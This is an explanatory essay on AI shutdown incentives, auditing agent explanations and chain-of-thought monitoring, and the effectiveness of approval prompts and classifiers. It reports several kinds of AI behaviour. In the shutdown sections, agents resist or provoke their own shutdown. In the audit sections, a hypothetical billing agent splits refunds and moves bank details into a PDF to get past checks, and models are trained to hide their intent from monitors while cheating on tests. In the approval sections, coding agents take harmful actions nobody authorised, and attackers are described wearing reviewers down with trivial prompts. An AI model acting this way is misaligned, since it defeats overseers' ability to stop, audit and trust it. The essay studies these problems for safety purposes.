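The original game has no penalty for waiting. If the customer's delay reduces the company's benefit by more than 0.56, the second overseer is no longer worth consulting, and an agent that cares only about the company's benefit has a reason to bypass her. The third overseer is not worth consulting even without a delay.

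"The Off-Switch Game" finds that an agent has more reason to accept being stopped when it is less certain of its judgement, and less reason when its overseer makes more mistakes. An agent that is certain gains nothing by waiting for the overseer and loses whenever the overseer is wrong. The paper gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. Making the agent doubt everything would leave it unable to pick out useful actions to propose. In the paper's simulations, the agent was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

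*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when the person is imperfectly rational, uncertainty is necessary but no longer sufficient for the agent to leave its switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that their agent can learn what the person wants only from the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

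*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines cases where a person and an AI agent know different things. For example, the bank may have confirmed a duplicate payment to the agent but not to the employee, who would block the refund as unproven. Even an agent that shares her aims completely could have a reason to bypass her. In this case, a good explanation would make the agent easier to stop safely, because she would not block the refund if she knew about the confirmation.

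### Paying a system to shut down

Another approach is to reward the agent for shutting down, so that it loses nothing when someone presses the button. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) showed in *Corrigibility* how hard it is to set this reward at the right level. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. It must also not deceive them, should repair broken safety measures or at least report the failure, and must pass these properties on to any agents it creates.

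In an invented example, an agent expects to earn 10 if it keeps working, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. By giving up 1 of the 10, it could lower that chance to 10%, perhaps by hiding a mistake, or raise it to 90% by making an obvious one. The table shows the average reward of each choice:

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
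|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | **14.4** |

If an agent expects less reward from being shut down than from continuing its task, it tries to prevent shutdown. If it expects more, it tries to get itself shut down, and if it can't reach its own shutdown button, it might do damage to make people press it. The two rewards must be equal for it to do neither. The reward it expects from continuing changes as it works, so a fixed reward for shutting down soon stops matching it.

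Soares and colleagues therefore studied Armstrong's utility indifference technique, which continually adjusts the reward. After the shutdown button is pressed, the agent receives the reward it would have expected without the press. It then shuts down when told to and will not give up anything to make a press more or less likely. But they found two faults in the technique.

If an agent receives a compensating reward for being shut down, it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make a program it creates obey the stop button, because the reward makes up for anything it loses in a shutdown. The agent would also get itself shut down whenever things went badly. Suppose it receives a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so its expected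 reward without a press is 10. The compensating reward matches that figure, so the agent expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed, and it builds the arm.

Soares and colleagues concluded that no known method met all their requirements. A year before the off-switch game, they also doubted that uncertainty would be enough to make an agent accept being stopped. An agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and ask people, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

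### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) extends this result beyond agents that maximise a single number. He models an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to get it pressed. "Prefers" means only that the agent acts as if it had a preference. He proves three theorems about agents that satisfy certain conditions, most of which seem sensible.

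Under the first theorem, an agent that prefers the outcome where the button isn't pressed will reliably choose to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers the outcome where it is pressed will try to cause one. The theorem assumes that the agent meets some consistency conditions, thinks at least one step ahead, and is indifferent to tampering with the button for its own sake.

The second theorem shows that such preferences are hard to avoid. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer. Its run can be short or long, and in either case it can discover from 0 to 5 facts, which gives 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2. It prefers a long run with 3 facts to a long run with 2, so it must also prefer the long run with 3 to the short run with 3. For each short run,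 then, there is at most one long run that the agent likes equally well. So it is indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, and in the other 30 or more it has a reason to influence the button. An agent with no preference between more and fewer facts would avoid this, but it would be useless.

Tampering with a shutdown button takes time and resources, but this may not deter a patient agent, one willing to give up something now for more later. Thornley's third theorem is that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to control its own button. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and someone is going to shut it down tomorrow morning. It will give up today's 50 facts to prevent the shutdown and discover the 101. An agent that values tomorrow's facts at 40% of today's would not, because 101 × 0.4 is only about 40. But it would also refuse to spend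 a day working to double its results, and a company that wants an agent for long projects needs one that would accept that trade. This tension holds for any agent that meets the theorem's conditions, not just one with a badly chosen reward.

Developers could train the agent to be averse to tampering with its shutdown. Thornley thinks this is only part of a solution, because an agent could obstruct a shutdown in many ways, such as making threats, hiding its conduct, building a decoy button or copying itself elsewhere. Training against each known method might produce a general aversion or only an aversion to those methods, and nobody can yet reliably tell which. The aversion might also be too weak to prevent tampering when the agent has an unusually large opportunity.

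### Agents with incomplete preferences

The proofs of the second and third theorems assume that, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley proposes dropping this assumption. His agents have preferences only between runs of the same length, a condition abbreviated as POST. The fact-finding agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 in a short run, and 5 to 4 in a long one, but it would have no preference in any of the 36 mixed pairs. This differs from indifference because the agent would still have no preference if a fact were added to one side, whereas an indifferent agent would then prefer that side.

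Such an agent considers each possible run length separately. If it spent an hour blocking the shutdown button, it would discover fewer facts in a short run and fewer in a long one. The hour would only change the odds of a short or long run, and the agent gives those odds no weight. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) argues that agents of this kind could be both useful and willing to shut down.

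Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents with a reward that shrinks when an agent repeatedly chooses runs of the same length, so that it learns to choose between lengths at random. In small grid worlds, where agents collect coins and can press a button that prolongs the game, the agents chose between lengths almost as randomly as possible and collected nearly as many coins as possible at each length.

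### Objections and replies

Thorstad's first objection, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), is that an agent trained in this way can give up large rewards. If a short game offers one coin and a longer one offers a hundred, the agent still picks each about half the time and averages about 50 coins. An ordinary agent would press the button for the longer game and collect a hundred. The trained agent would still pick each game about half the time if the longer one offered a million. Thorstad compares it to a man who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying affects whether he goes.

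According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the total number of coins. Thornley would reply that the agent's indifference to the length of its run is what makes it safe, since an agent that values longer runs has a reason to prolong them. Thorstad and Thornley are both right about the trade-off, and how serious it is depends on the job. The billing agent rarely needs to extend its own run. But if its login were about to expire halfway through a week's work, it would not pay even a small fee to renew it, so the company would have to handle renewals itself.

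Thorstad's second objection is that the theorems don't account for the effect of asking an agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something foul than drop it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running and still prefer to stop once someone asks. The request may change what the agent expects to happen if it continues, because people who urgently demand a stop probably know of some danger. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also count ignoring them as a bad outcome in itself.

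This would give the agent an aversion to tampering, so Thornley's doubts about whether training can make such an aversion general and strong enough apply here too. Thorstad answers that an agent can fall well short of always doing what people want without ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe. That is plausible, but his paper is about stops that avert existential catastrophe, and most stops have lower stakes. In the refund example, the employee stops payments at random, so a sensible agent would not treat a stop as evidence that anything is wrong. To comply, it would have to value obedience for its own sake.

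Other researchers argue more generally that avoiding shutdown is the best course under most possible goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) replies that what holds for most possible goals is little evidence of how one particular agent will behave. Thorstad also argues that a model trained to respect requests may respect an unfamiliar request to shut down, just as a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one.

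### How far this applies to language-model agents

Experiments since 2025 have found that some language models avoid or obstruct shutdown in artificial tests, although Thorstad cites evidence that clearer instructions can sharply reduce or end this behaviour. The theory of idealised agents is only a partial guide to this, because language-model agents learn and choose differently.

Orseau and Armstrong's agents learn while people interrupt them. The billing agent probably doesn't, because its developer trained the model beforehand. The interruption problem then arises in training and depends on how the developer scores stopped runs. If a stopped run counts as a failure, the arithmetic of the payment form applies. If it gets full credit, the bottom row of the shutdown table applies to difficult tasks, where the agent would expect a lower score if it continued and could gain by getting itself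 stopped. Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding stopped runs can also introduce a bias. For example, if employees mostly stop bad refunds, the remaining runs make the agent's refunds look better than they are.

The proofs that Q-learning is safely interruptible don't directly apply to language models, which developers commonly train with policy-gradient methods. These methods make whatever earned a high reward more likely, without learning a separate value for every action. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all such methods can be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for reinforcement learning, groups policy-gradient methods with Sarsa as not safely interruptible, though a simple change can sometimes fix this.

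A language model can also plan around a stop that it has never experienced. The billing agent might read in old tickets that employees hold refunds above €100, and split a €150 refund into smaller ones on its first day. Safe interruptibility does not prevent this, because the agent did not learn it from being interrupted. Thornley's theorems are more relevant, but they assume stable preferences, and a model's choices can change with the wording of its instructions. Thornley's conditions therefore describe present agents less well than the more consistent and patient ones that developers may be moving towards.

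Even if the agent calculates nothing, the company can use the off-switch calculation to decide which refunds should wait for the employee. The company would estimate how often refunds are bad, how many of the bad ones she catches and what a delay costs. It can also change the agent's score so that waiting raises it, for example by giving credit for asking about a doubtful refund.

Stop mechanisms outside the agent work whatever its incentives are, provided that someone uses them. The employee decides whether to stop a refund partly from what the agent has written about it. If training rewarded the agent only when a refund went through, writing a reassuring summary would have helped it earn that reward, just as splitting the payment would have.

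## When does an explanation get in the way of an audit?

An explanation gets in the way of an audit when people treat it as evidence, or when whoever writes it gains by leaving something out. If the billing agent's reassuring summary goes into the log as a record of what happened, it may mislead the employee and later an auditor, even if every sentence in it is true.

### Letters that are true one at a time

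Suppose a lender's model approves anyone who meets the threshold for either income or length of employment. An applicant who fails both has two true reasons for her refusal, because meeting either threshold would have got her the loan. In one year, 500 men and 500 women fail both, and the lender always tells the men that their employment is too short and the women that their income is too low.

The men get the more useful letter. Many of them will pass the employment threshold just by staying in their jobs, and they know to apply again. The women would also pass by staying, but their letters point them towards better-paid work. A woman who changes jobs for a higher salary that is still below the salary threshold resets her length of employment to zero.

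An auditor who checks the letters one by one finds nothing wrong. When she raises a refused woman's income in the model, the model approves the loan, so the letter is true. All 1,000 letters pass this check.

The auditor can see the pattern only when she sorts the letters by sex, but then she needs only a few. If the lender had tossed a coin to choose each reason, the chance that ten letters to men would all give employment as the reason and ten to women would all give income is (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million. But a lender that always gave the reason with the larger shortfall would also send women more letters about income if the women who applied earned less. To tell steering from such a rule, the auditor has to compare men and women with the same figures. She needs each applicant's inputs and sex, the letter as sent, and the rule by which the lender chose the reason. If the pattern followed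 ethnicity instead of sex, many lenders would have no record of applicants' ethnicity.

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on how people can challenge automated decisions. It lists explanations and tools for outside scrutiny as separate features of a system. That distinction fits this case, since the letters explain decisions but prevent outside scrutiny. The review also includes the idea of passing every decision through a second, possibly public, system that records them all. If the letters went through that system too, outsiders could do the sorting.

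The lender could also give both reasons. That works for a model with two inputs, but decisions by real credit models have far more reasons than fit in a letter.

### When the explainer and the reader want different things

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, start from the interests of those who give and receive an explanation. A company that builds a skin cancer detector and the doctors who use it both want helpful explanations. A bank and an applicant it has refused have different aims, because the applicant may use the explanation to contest the refusal and the bank knows it.

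The first of three steps in their argument is that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. They found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every individual in the German Credit Dataset, which describes each borrower by 20 features.

The second step is that the provider chooses the explanation method and its settings, the exact model, and often the comparison data, and these choices determine which reason is given. Bordt and colleagues ran four methods on the same person and the same model and got four different explanations. SHAP gave heavy weight to the first feature, while DiCE gave most weight to the ninth. In another test, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet their SHAP explanations differed even for a person on whom they agreed. All of these choices are defensible, so neither an applicant nor a judge can easily call the result wrong. Other researchers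 have shown that providers can also manipulate explanations outright.

To check whether the explanations relate to the model at all, an examiner must be able to submit cases to the model and see its decisions. Bordt and colleagues argue that she then no longer needs the explanations, because she can test the decisions for discrimination directly on data she chooses. With full access to the source code and training data, she could rule out tampering, but she would still have no correct explanation to compare with the provider's.

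This advice works for a lender whose model secretly rejects applicants from certain postcodes, but not for the letters to men and women. The model makes the same decision for a man and a woman with the same figures, so testing its decisions won't reveal the unequal treatment, which is entirely in the explanations. An auditor therefore has to examine explanations as a company's acts towards its customers, as well as testing the model.

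Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to leave companies this discretion should forbid black-box models for such decisions and require simple ones. They acknowledge that they know of no research on simple models used between parties with opposing interests. The lender's rule is very simple, with only two thresholds, yet the lender can still choose which way to get the loan its letters mention. Publishing the rule would prevent this, because every applicant could then see both ways.

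Companies often refuse to publish their models, and later work has looked for a way around this. *ExpProof* (2025) responds directly to Bordt and colleagues with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It addresses cases where a company keeps its model confidential and could swap it for particular applicants or change it after an audit. By attaching a proof to each explanation, a lender could show that the explanation came from the agreed model and method while keeping the model secret.

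*NanoZK* (2026) applies similar proofs to the outputs of language models. The provider first publishes a code computed from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The code commits the provider to that model without revealing the weights, much as a hash fixes a log entry. The provider then proves that a given output came from that model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a provider that used a cheaper model or invented the output would have a negligible chance of passing the check. The auditor never sees the weights and may see only a code for the customer's input, but the provider sees the input itself.

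These proofs deal with swapped models and invented explanations, but the lender can still choose which true reason a customer hears. A proof that more income would have got the woman her loan is valid, and so is a proof about her employment. The lender loses that choice only if it must also prove that it followed a rule for picking the reason, such as "give the reason with the smaller shortfall". Somebody still has to agree on the rule, and Bordt and colleagues are right that mathematics cannot supply it. But even an arbitrary rule, if fixed in advance, stops the lender from choosing applicant by applicant.

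### When the summary and the log disagree

With an agent, the more common problem is that the reasons written for the user do not match the actions. Chaduvula and colleagues point out that an agent reports its own reasoning, and that a tool result or a change in its memory may have more influence on the next step. Their remedy is the packet that puts an explanation next to its evidence and some sign of its reliability, which they call a Minimal Explanation Packet. For the refund email, with rule checks as the sign of reliability, it might look like this:

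| Agent's summary | Inputs and outputs in the log | Rule check |
|---|---|---|
| Found a duplicate payment | Customer record lists two payments for one bill | Passed |
| Drafted a refund email | Draft 1 contains the account number; mail system blocks it | Blocked |
| Removed the bank details | Text of draft 2 has no account number; attached PDF does | Failed: blocked data in a later version |
| Sent the email after approval | Approval at 14:02; log doesn't show whether the employee opened the PDF | Undecidable |

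The third row is the useful one. An auditor with only the left-hand column would think the bank details had been removed, and one with only the middle column might need an hour to find the mismatch.

If the agent both writes the packet's summary and picks its evidence, it can attach the text of draft 2 and leave out the PDF. To keep the parts independent, the mail system and the other tools should write the middle column, and a separate program should run the checks. Even then, an auditor has to infer which piece of information led the agent to make the PDF because, as Nian and colleagues note, a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on.

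*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) reverses the order by first building a structured report from the run and then turning that report into plain language, so nobody has to reconcile the two afterwards. For each task requirement, the report records whether the agent's next action implies that it considered the requirement met, and what evidence there was. It separates evidence in the agent's own notes from evidence returned by the environment, such as tool outputs. In the refund case, the agent sent the email as if it had met the requirement "no bank details in the email". The only evidence that it had is its own note, because no tool scanned the attachment. The plain-language version could then tell the employee that the agent treated the bank details as removed without outside confirmation.

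An explanation built this way follows the log closely, but it leaves out part of what people want to know. It covers what the agent did and what it seems to have taken as settled, but the employee can't learn from it whether the agent moved the number by accident or to get past the rule. Only the agent's reasoning might show that, and the company may not be able to read it.

### Summaries in place of the full reasoning

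Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers using its Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes, or get an empty field, which is the default on recent models. Anthropic says it summarises to prevent misuse, and the main benefit of the empty field is that the answer starts sooner. Several recent models may refuse if asked to put their reasoning in the answer instead. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but the Claude 4 models return summaries.

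The full text still exists in an encrypted copy that comes with each response. Anthropic holds the key, and the developer sends the copy back unchanged so that the model can pick up its earlier reasoning. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, describes opening the session logs of Anthropic's coding agent to inspect that reasoning and finding a 600-character signature with no readable text. If an energy company built its billing agent on such a model, it could store everything it received in an intact hash chain and its auditor still couldn't read the full reasoning.

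A summary may be accurate and still lack what the auditor needs. Anthropic describes its summaries as preserving the key ideas. If the agent considered in passing that the mail system doesn't scan attachments, a summariser could reasonably leave that out, even though it is the one sentence an auditor would look for. Emmons and colleagues reported high scores for legibility and coverage in 2025, but they rated the internal reasoning and deliberately excluded summaries written for users, so their scores don't show whether such summaries keep what an auditor needs.

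OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared monitors that read a model's full chain of thought with monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. The monitors had to predict something about the model's behaviour, such as whether it had relied on a hint or cheated on a coding task. Across 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, the monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting.

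The researchers also asked the models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done something sketchy. Monitors improved more when they could read the reasoning the models wrote before replying than when they saw only the replies. OpenAI concludes that the models "are not forthcoming in their answers to the user". A customer-service agent's answers about its own conduct are therefore a weaker source than its private reasoning. But the reasoning has limits too. Monitorability was very low on one test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is flattering the user, and flattery is a likely fault in customer-facing systems.

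### Reasoning that someone has trained to look good

Publishing a model's full reasoning could make that reasoning worse evidence for an audit. If customers read it, the company will want it short, polite and free of embarrassing remarks, and a developer can train a model to write that way. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, found that a little training against a monitor that reads the reasoning made agents behave better, but too much taught them to hide their intent and keep cheating. It advises developers not to apply strong training pressure directly to the chain of thought, even if performance suffers somewhat.

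OpenAI's stated policy follows from this. The company describes the chain of thought as a private space where the model can think without punishment, and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls monitorable reasoning an important part of the company's safety strategy. Withholding the text from users takes away one reason to polish it. But it also means that only people at the company whose model is being examined can read the most informative record.

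Indirect pressure can have a similar effect. Shorter reasoning costs less to generate and is easier to read. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly and had another model score its reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage combined. On one set of hard science questions, the average fell slightly, from 3.79 to 3.48, after 200 training steps, even though nobody had trained the model to hide anything.

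OpenAI's 2025 evaluations found no material loss of monitorability in two of its large reinforcement learning runs, and some gain early on. Two runs are little evidence, and OpenAI has since reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also noted that developers could use a smaller model that reasons for longer in place of a larger model that reasons briefly. The smaller model can perform nearly as well and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power.

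Anwar and colleagues tried to repair the damage with further training. Their method rewards reasoning that makes the output easier to predict. For each question the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output, and each pair earns

reward = (1 / length of output) × [ ln P(output given its own reasoning) − ln (average of P(output given each chain of thought)) ]

Suppose the billing agent has to answer "send" or "hold" and writes two chains of thought. After the first, the probability of "send" is 0.9, and after the second it is 0.1, so the average is 0.5. If the first run ends in "send", it scores ln 0.9 − ln 0.5, or about 0.59. If both chains were polite generalities that left the probability at 0.5, it would score 0. The method concentrates on the least informative chains. A separate penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow from given reasoning,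 and so from giving ordinary words a private meaning.

On the science questions, this training won back 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the saving in length. On a set of competition mathematics problems it won back only 24%. A harder test used a small general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the researchers had trained on programming tasks to pass visible tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. Cheating here means passing the visible tests and failing hidden ones:

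| Version of the model | Cheats | Solves the task properly | Cheats the monitor catches | False alarms on other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Retrained without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Retrained with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

In 1,000 tasks, the monitor would have missed about 850 cheats before the retraining and about 170 after retraining with the penalty. Most of that improvement comes from the model cheating less, and the monitor still misses more than half of the remaining cheats. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their objective does not distinguish between a model that reveals what it does and one that starts doing something else. They damaged these models on purpose, so the results show that a developer can undo some known damage. The results are weaker evidence about a model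 whose reasoning has become uninformative in ways nobody has noticed.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

A company willing to explain its decisions fully may have to disclose information it is entitled or obliged to protect. Suppose a refused applicant earns €1,900 a month, and the lender's letter tells her that she needed €300 more. She can work out that the income threshold is €2,200. Another applicant's letter reveals the threshold for employment. If the lender uses only these two thresholds, a competitor with both letters knows its whole model. If the lender instead explains a refusal by comparing the applicant with a real borrower it approved, it reveals that borrower's salary.

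Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the EU's highest court would have to settle how much the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to explain. The court largely did so on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit insufficient. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR because it neither provided "meaningful information about the logic involved" nor adequately justified why it could not. The court that had to enforce that finding then asked the EU court what the firm must do in practice.

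According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its judgment, a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. A counterfactual explanation, which tells customers how far different data would have changed the result, may be appropriate. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. According to the data protection site datenschutz notizen, the court also found that a detailed description of every step is not enough and that the information must relate to the individual case.

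The lender's steered letters would probably fall short of this standard. A letter that mentions only income does not describe a rule under which either income or employment would be enough. With a hundred inputs, the company again has to choose which ones to mention, and the press release contains no rule for choosing.

The Court held that the GDPR does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access to information when disclosure would endanger a trade secret. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer gets. It might, for instance, let the lender keep its formula secret but make it state which data counted and what change would have altered the result.

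This procedure takes the decision away from the party with the most to hide, so it is the strongest answer so far to Bordt and colleagues' worry about opposed interests. But it is slow. In a dispute over a contract worth €10 a month, the customer needed one Austrian court to establish the infringement, another to enforce that finding, and a ruling from Luxembourg in between. The authority must also be able to judge what it receives, and the procedure alone doesn't prove that the model handed over is the one that made the decision. The proofs described in *NanoZK* could show this if companies adopted them.

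### A complete log that nobody can read

A record can also fail in the opposite way, by including so much that it explains nothing. Suppose the full log of one refund email, with both drafts, every tool call and the agent's reasoning where available, runs to 20,000 words. At 250 words a minute, an auditor would need 80 minutes to read it, and 400 hours to read the logs of one day's 300 emails. A company could meet every condition for an audit and still escape scrutiny, because the auditor would have to find the retry somewhere in six million words. The Court's point about algorithms also applies to these logs, since disclosing everything doesn't necessarily inform the reader.

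Giving different readers different access goes some way towards solving this. Applied to the cases above, it might look like this:

| Reader | What they receive | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Reasons for her own case and the rule for choosing them | Other customers' letters, the full model |
| Employee | A packet that puts mismatches first | The agent's full reasoning |
| Auditor | The log, and every explanation as sent | Reasoning that the model's developer withholds |
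| Authority or court | Whatever the company claims is secret | Anything nobody recorded |

The arrangement works for the steered letters if the auditor gets the letters as well as the decisions. It also works for the PDF, because the mismatch is at the top of the employee's packet, and for trade secrets, which it handles as the Court prescribes. It doesn't work for withheld reasoning, because a company that uses someone else's model can't grant access to text it doesn't have. Either the developer would have to agree to open the encrypted copies for an auditor, or the company would have to use an open model and store the reasoning itself, along with all the personal data it mentions.

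Separate versions can also diverge. The best protection is to generate each explanation from the log and cite the entries it is based on, so that an auditor can trace a random sample. If 2% of the summaries misdescribe the log, a sample of 100 has about an 87% chance of containing at least one of them (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance. Checking 150 summaries against their cited entries takes twelve and a half hours at five minutes each. A sample of that size would also expose letters that always give women one reason and men another, but it would probably miss a fault that affects one email in 10,000.

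Auditors will increasingly use a language model to read the whole log, which may be the only way to find rare faults. The model's findings are another summary of the log, so the auditor also has to check a sample of them against the log, including some emails in which the model found nothing.

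## Do approval prompts protect people enough to justify the delay?

Approval prompts protect people when they are rare enough for someone to read each one. When prompts appear for every action, people soon click without reading, and the delay adds little safety. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write programs, run commands and change files. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, required approval by default before running a command or modifying a file. The agent waits for a response, so if the developer is in a meeting, work stops until she returns.

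### Nearly every prompt gets a yes

Approval fatigue is the decline in people's scrutiny as prompts accumulate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a developer who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous one will approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% could mean that users paid less attention, or that the agent proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

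When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, more often than they reject other approval prompts. Some of the difference must come from taste, since a developer can dislike a safe plan, but it suggests that the same people still read what they are asked to approve when there is something to think about.

Many users have also turned off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Most of these rules are very broad. About 43% of users allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost any command, and another 5% allow every command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

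### An experiment with one planted command

Anthropic tested people's attention to approval prompts directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did. Each tester saw one such command, so there were 1,053 in total.

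The company then gave the same commands to its automatic check, a classifier, which is a model that sorts each action into "allow" or "block". The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
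| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a person and the classifier had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. People refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the clearest sign of fatigue in the data, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick clickers from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make the swap. Some of the drop could therefore come from who reached the later prompts rather than from fatigue.

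If repeated prompts make reviewers less careful, attackers can exploit this. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. For example, an attacker could make an agent ask 50 trivial questions first, so that the reviewer is more likely to approve a harmful request.

The testers had less to lose than a developer working on her own project, which may have made them careless, though knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. The study also measured only missed dangers, so it does not show how many safe commands the testers refused. A person who refuses more commands overall will catch more dangerous ones.

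Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the result supports a change that makes the product faster to use. The company says that business-plan customers who adopted automatic checking ship about 25% more code changes, though busy teams may have been the first to adopt it. It also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. A model graded the harm, the sessions came only from accounts that allow the company to use their data, and users chose their own settings. If developers keep manual approval for their riskiest projects, those sessions would contain more harm regardless of which check was better.

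### What the classifier catches and what it lets through

Claude Code reads and searches files without a check. It also edits files inside the project without one, because the developer can undo the edits. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project in two passes. The first is quick and errs towards blocking. The second reasons step by step about whatever the first one flagged.

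In Anthropic's March tests, the first pass wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff, and adding the second pass cut this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had tried to do something harmful that its user had not authorised, adding the second pass raised the share allowed through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate with both passes could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. This test is harder than the one with planted commands, because the agent was trying to help and its actions looked like reasonable problem-solving. Some of these cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so attentive people do sometimes stop what the classifier would miss.

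In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A developer who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history, but the request resembles consent. The company tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

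The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's comments on those commands. Anthropic removed the comments so that a persuasive justification couldn't sway the verdict, and versions that included them, along with the tools' results, did worse on the test. The employee at the billing desk, by contrast, may read the agent's reassuring summary first. A check like the classifier can therefore work without the agent's explanation, but it can't catch a harmful intention behind an action that looks harmless.

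After a block, the agent gets the reason and may look for a safer route. It could also try to evade the block, as with the refund email, so the classifier checks each new attempt too. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

Outsiders have tested the system twice, both times at Anthropic's invitation. The safety company Apollo Research spliced artificial attacks into recordings of coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs later ran 72 attacks ten times each, with harmful instructions hidden in material that the agent would read. None succeeded against three Claude models with automatic checking on. But even with all permission checks off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the result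 mostly reflects the models' own resistance and provides very little evidence about the classifier.

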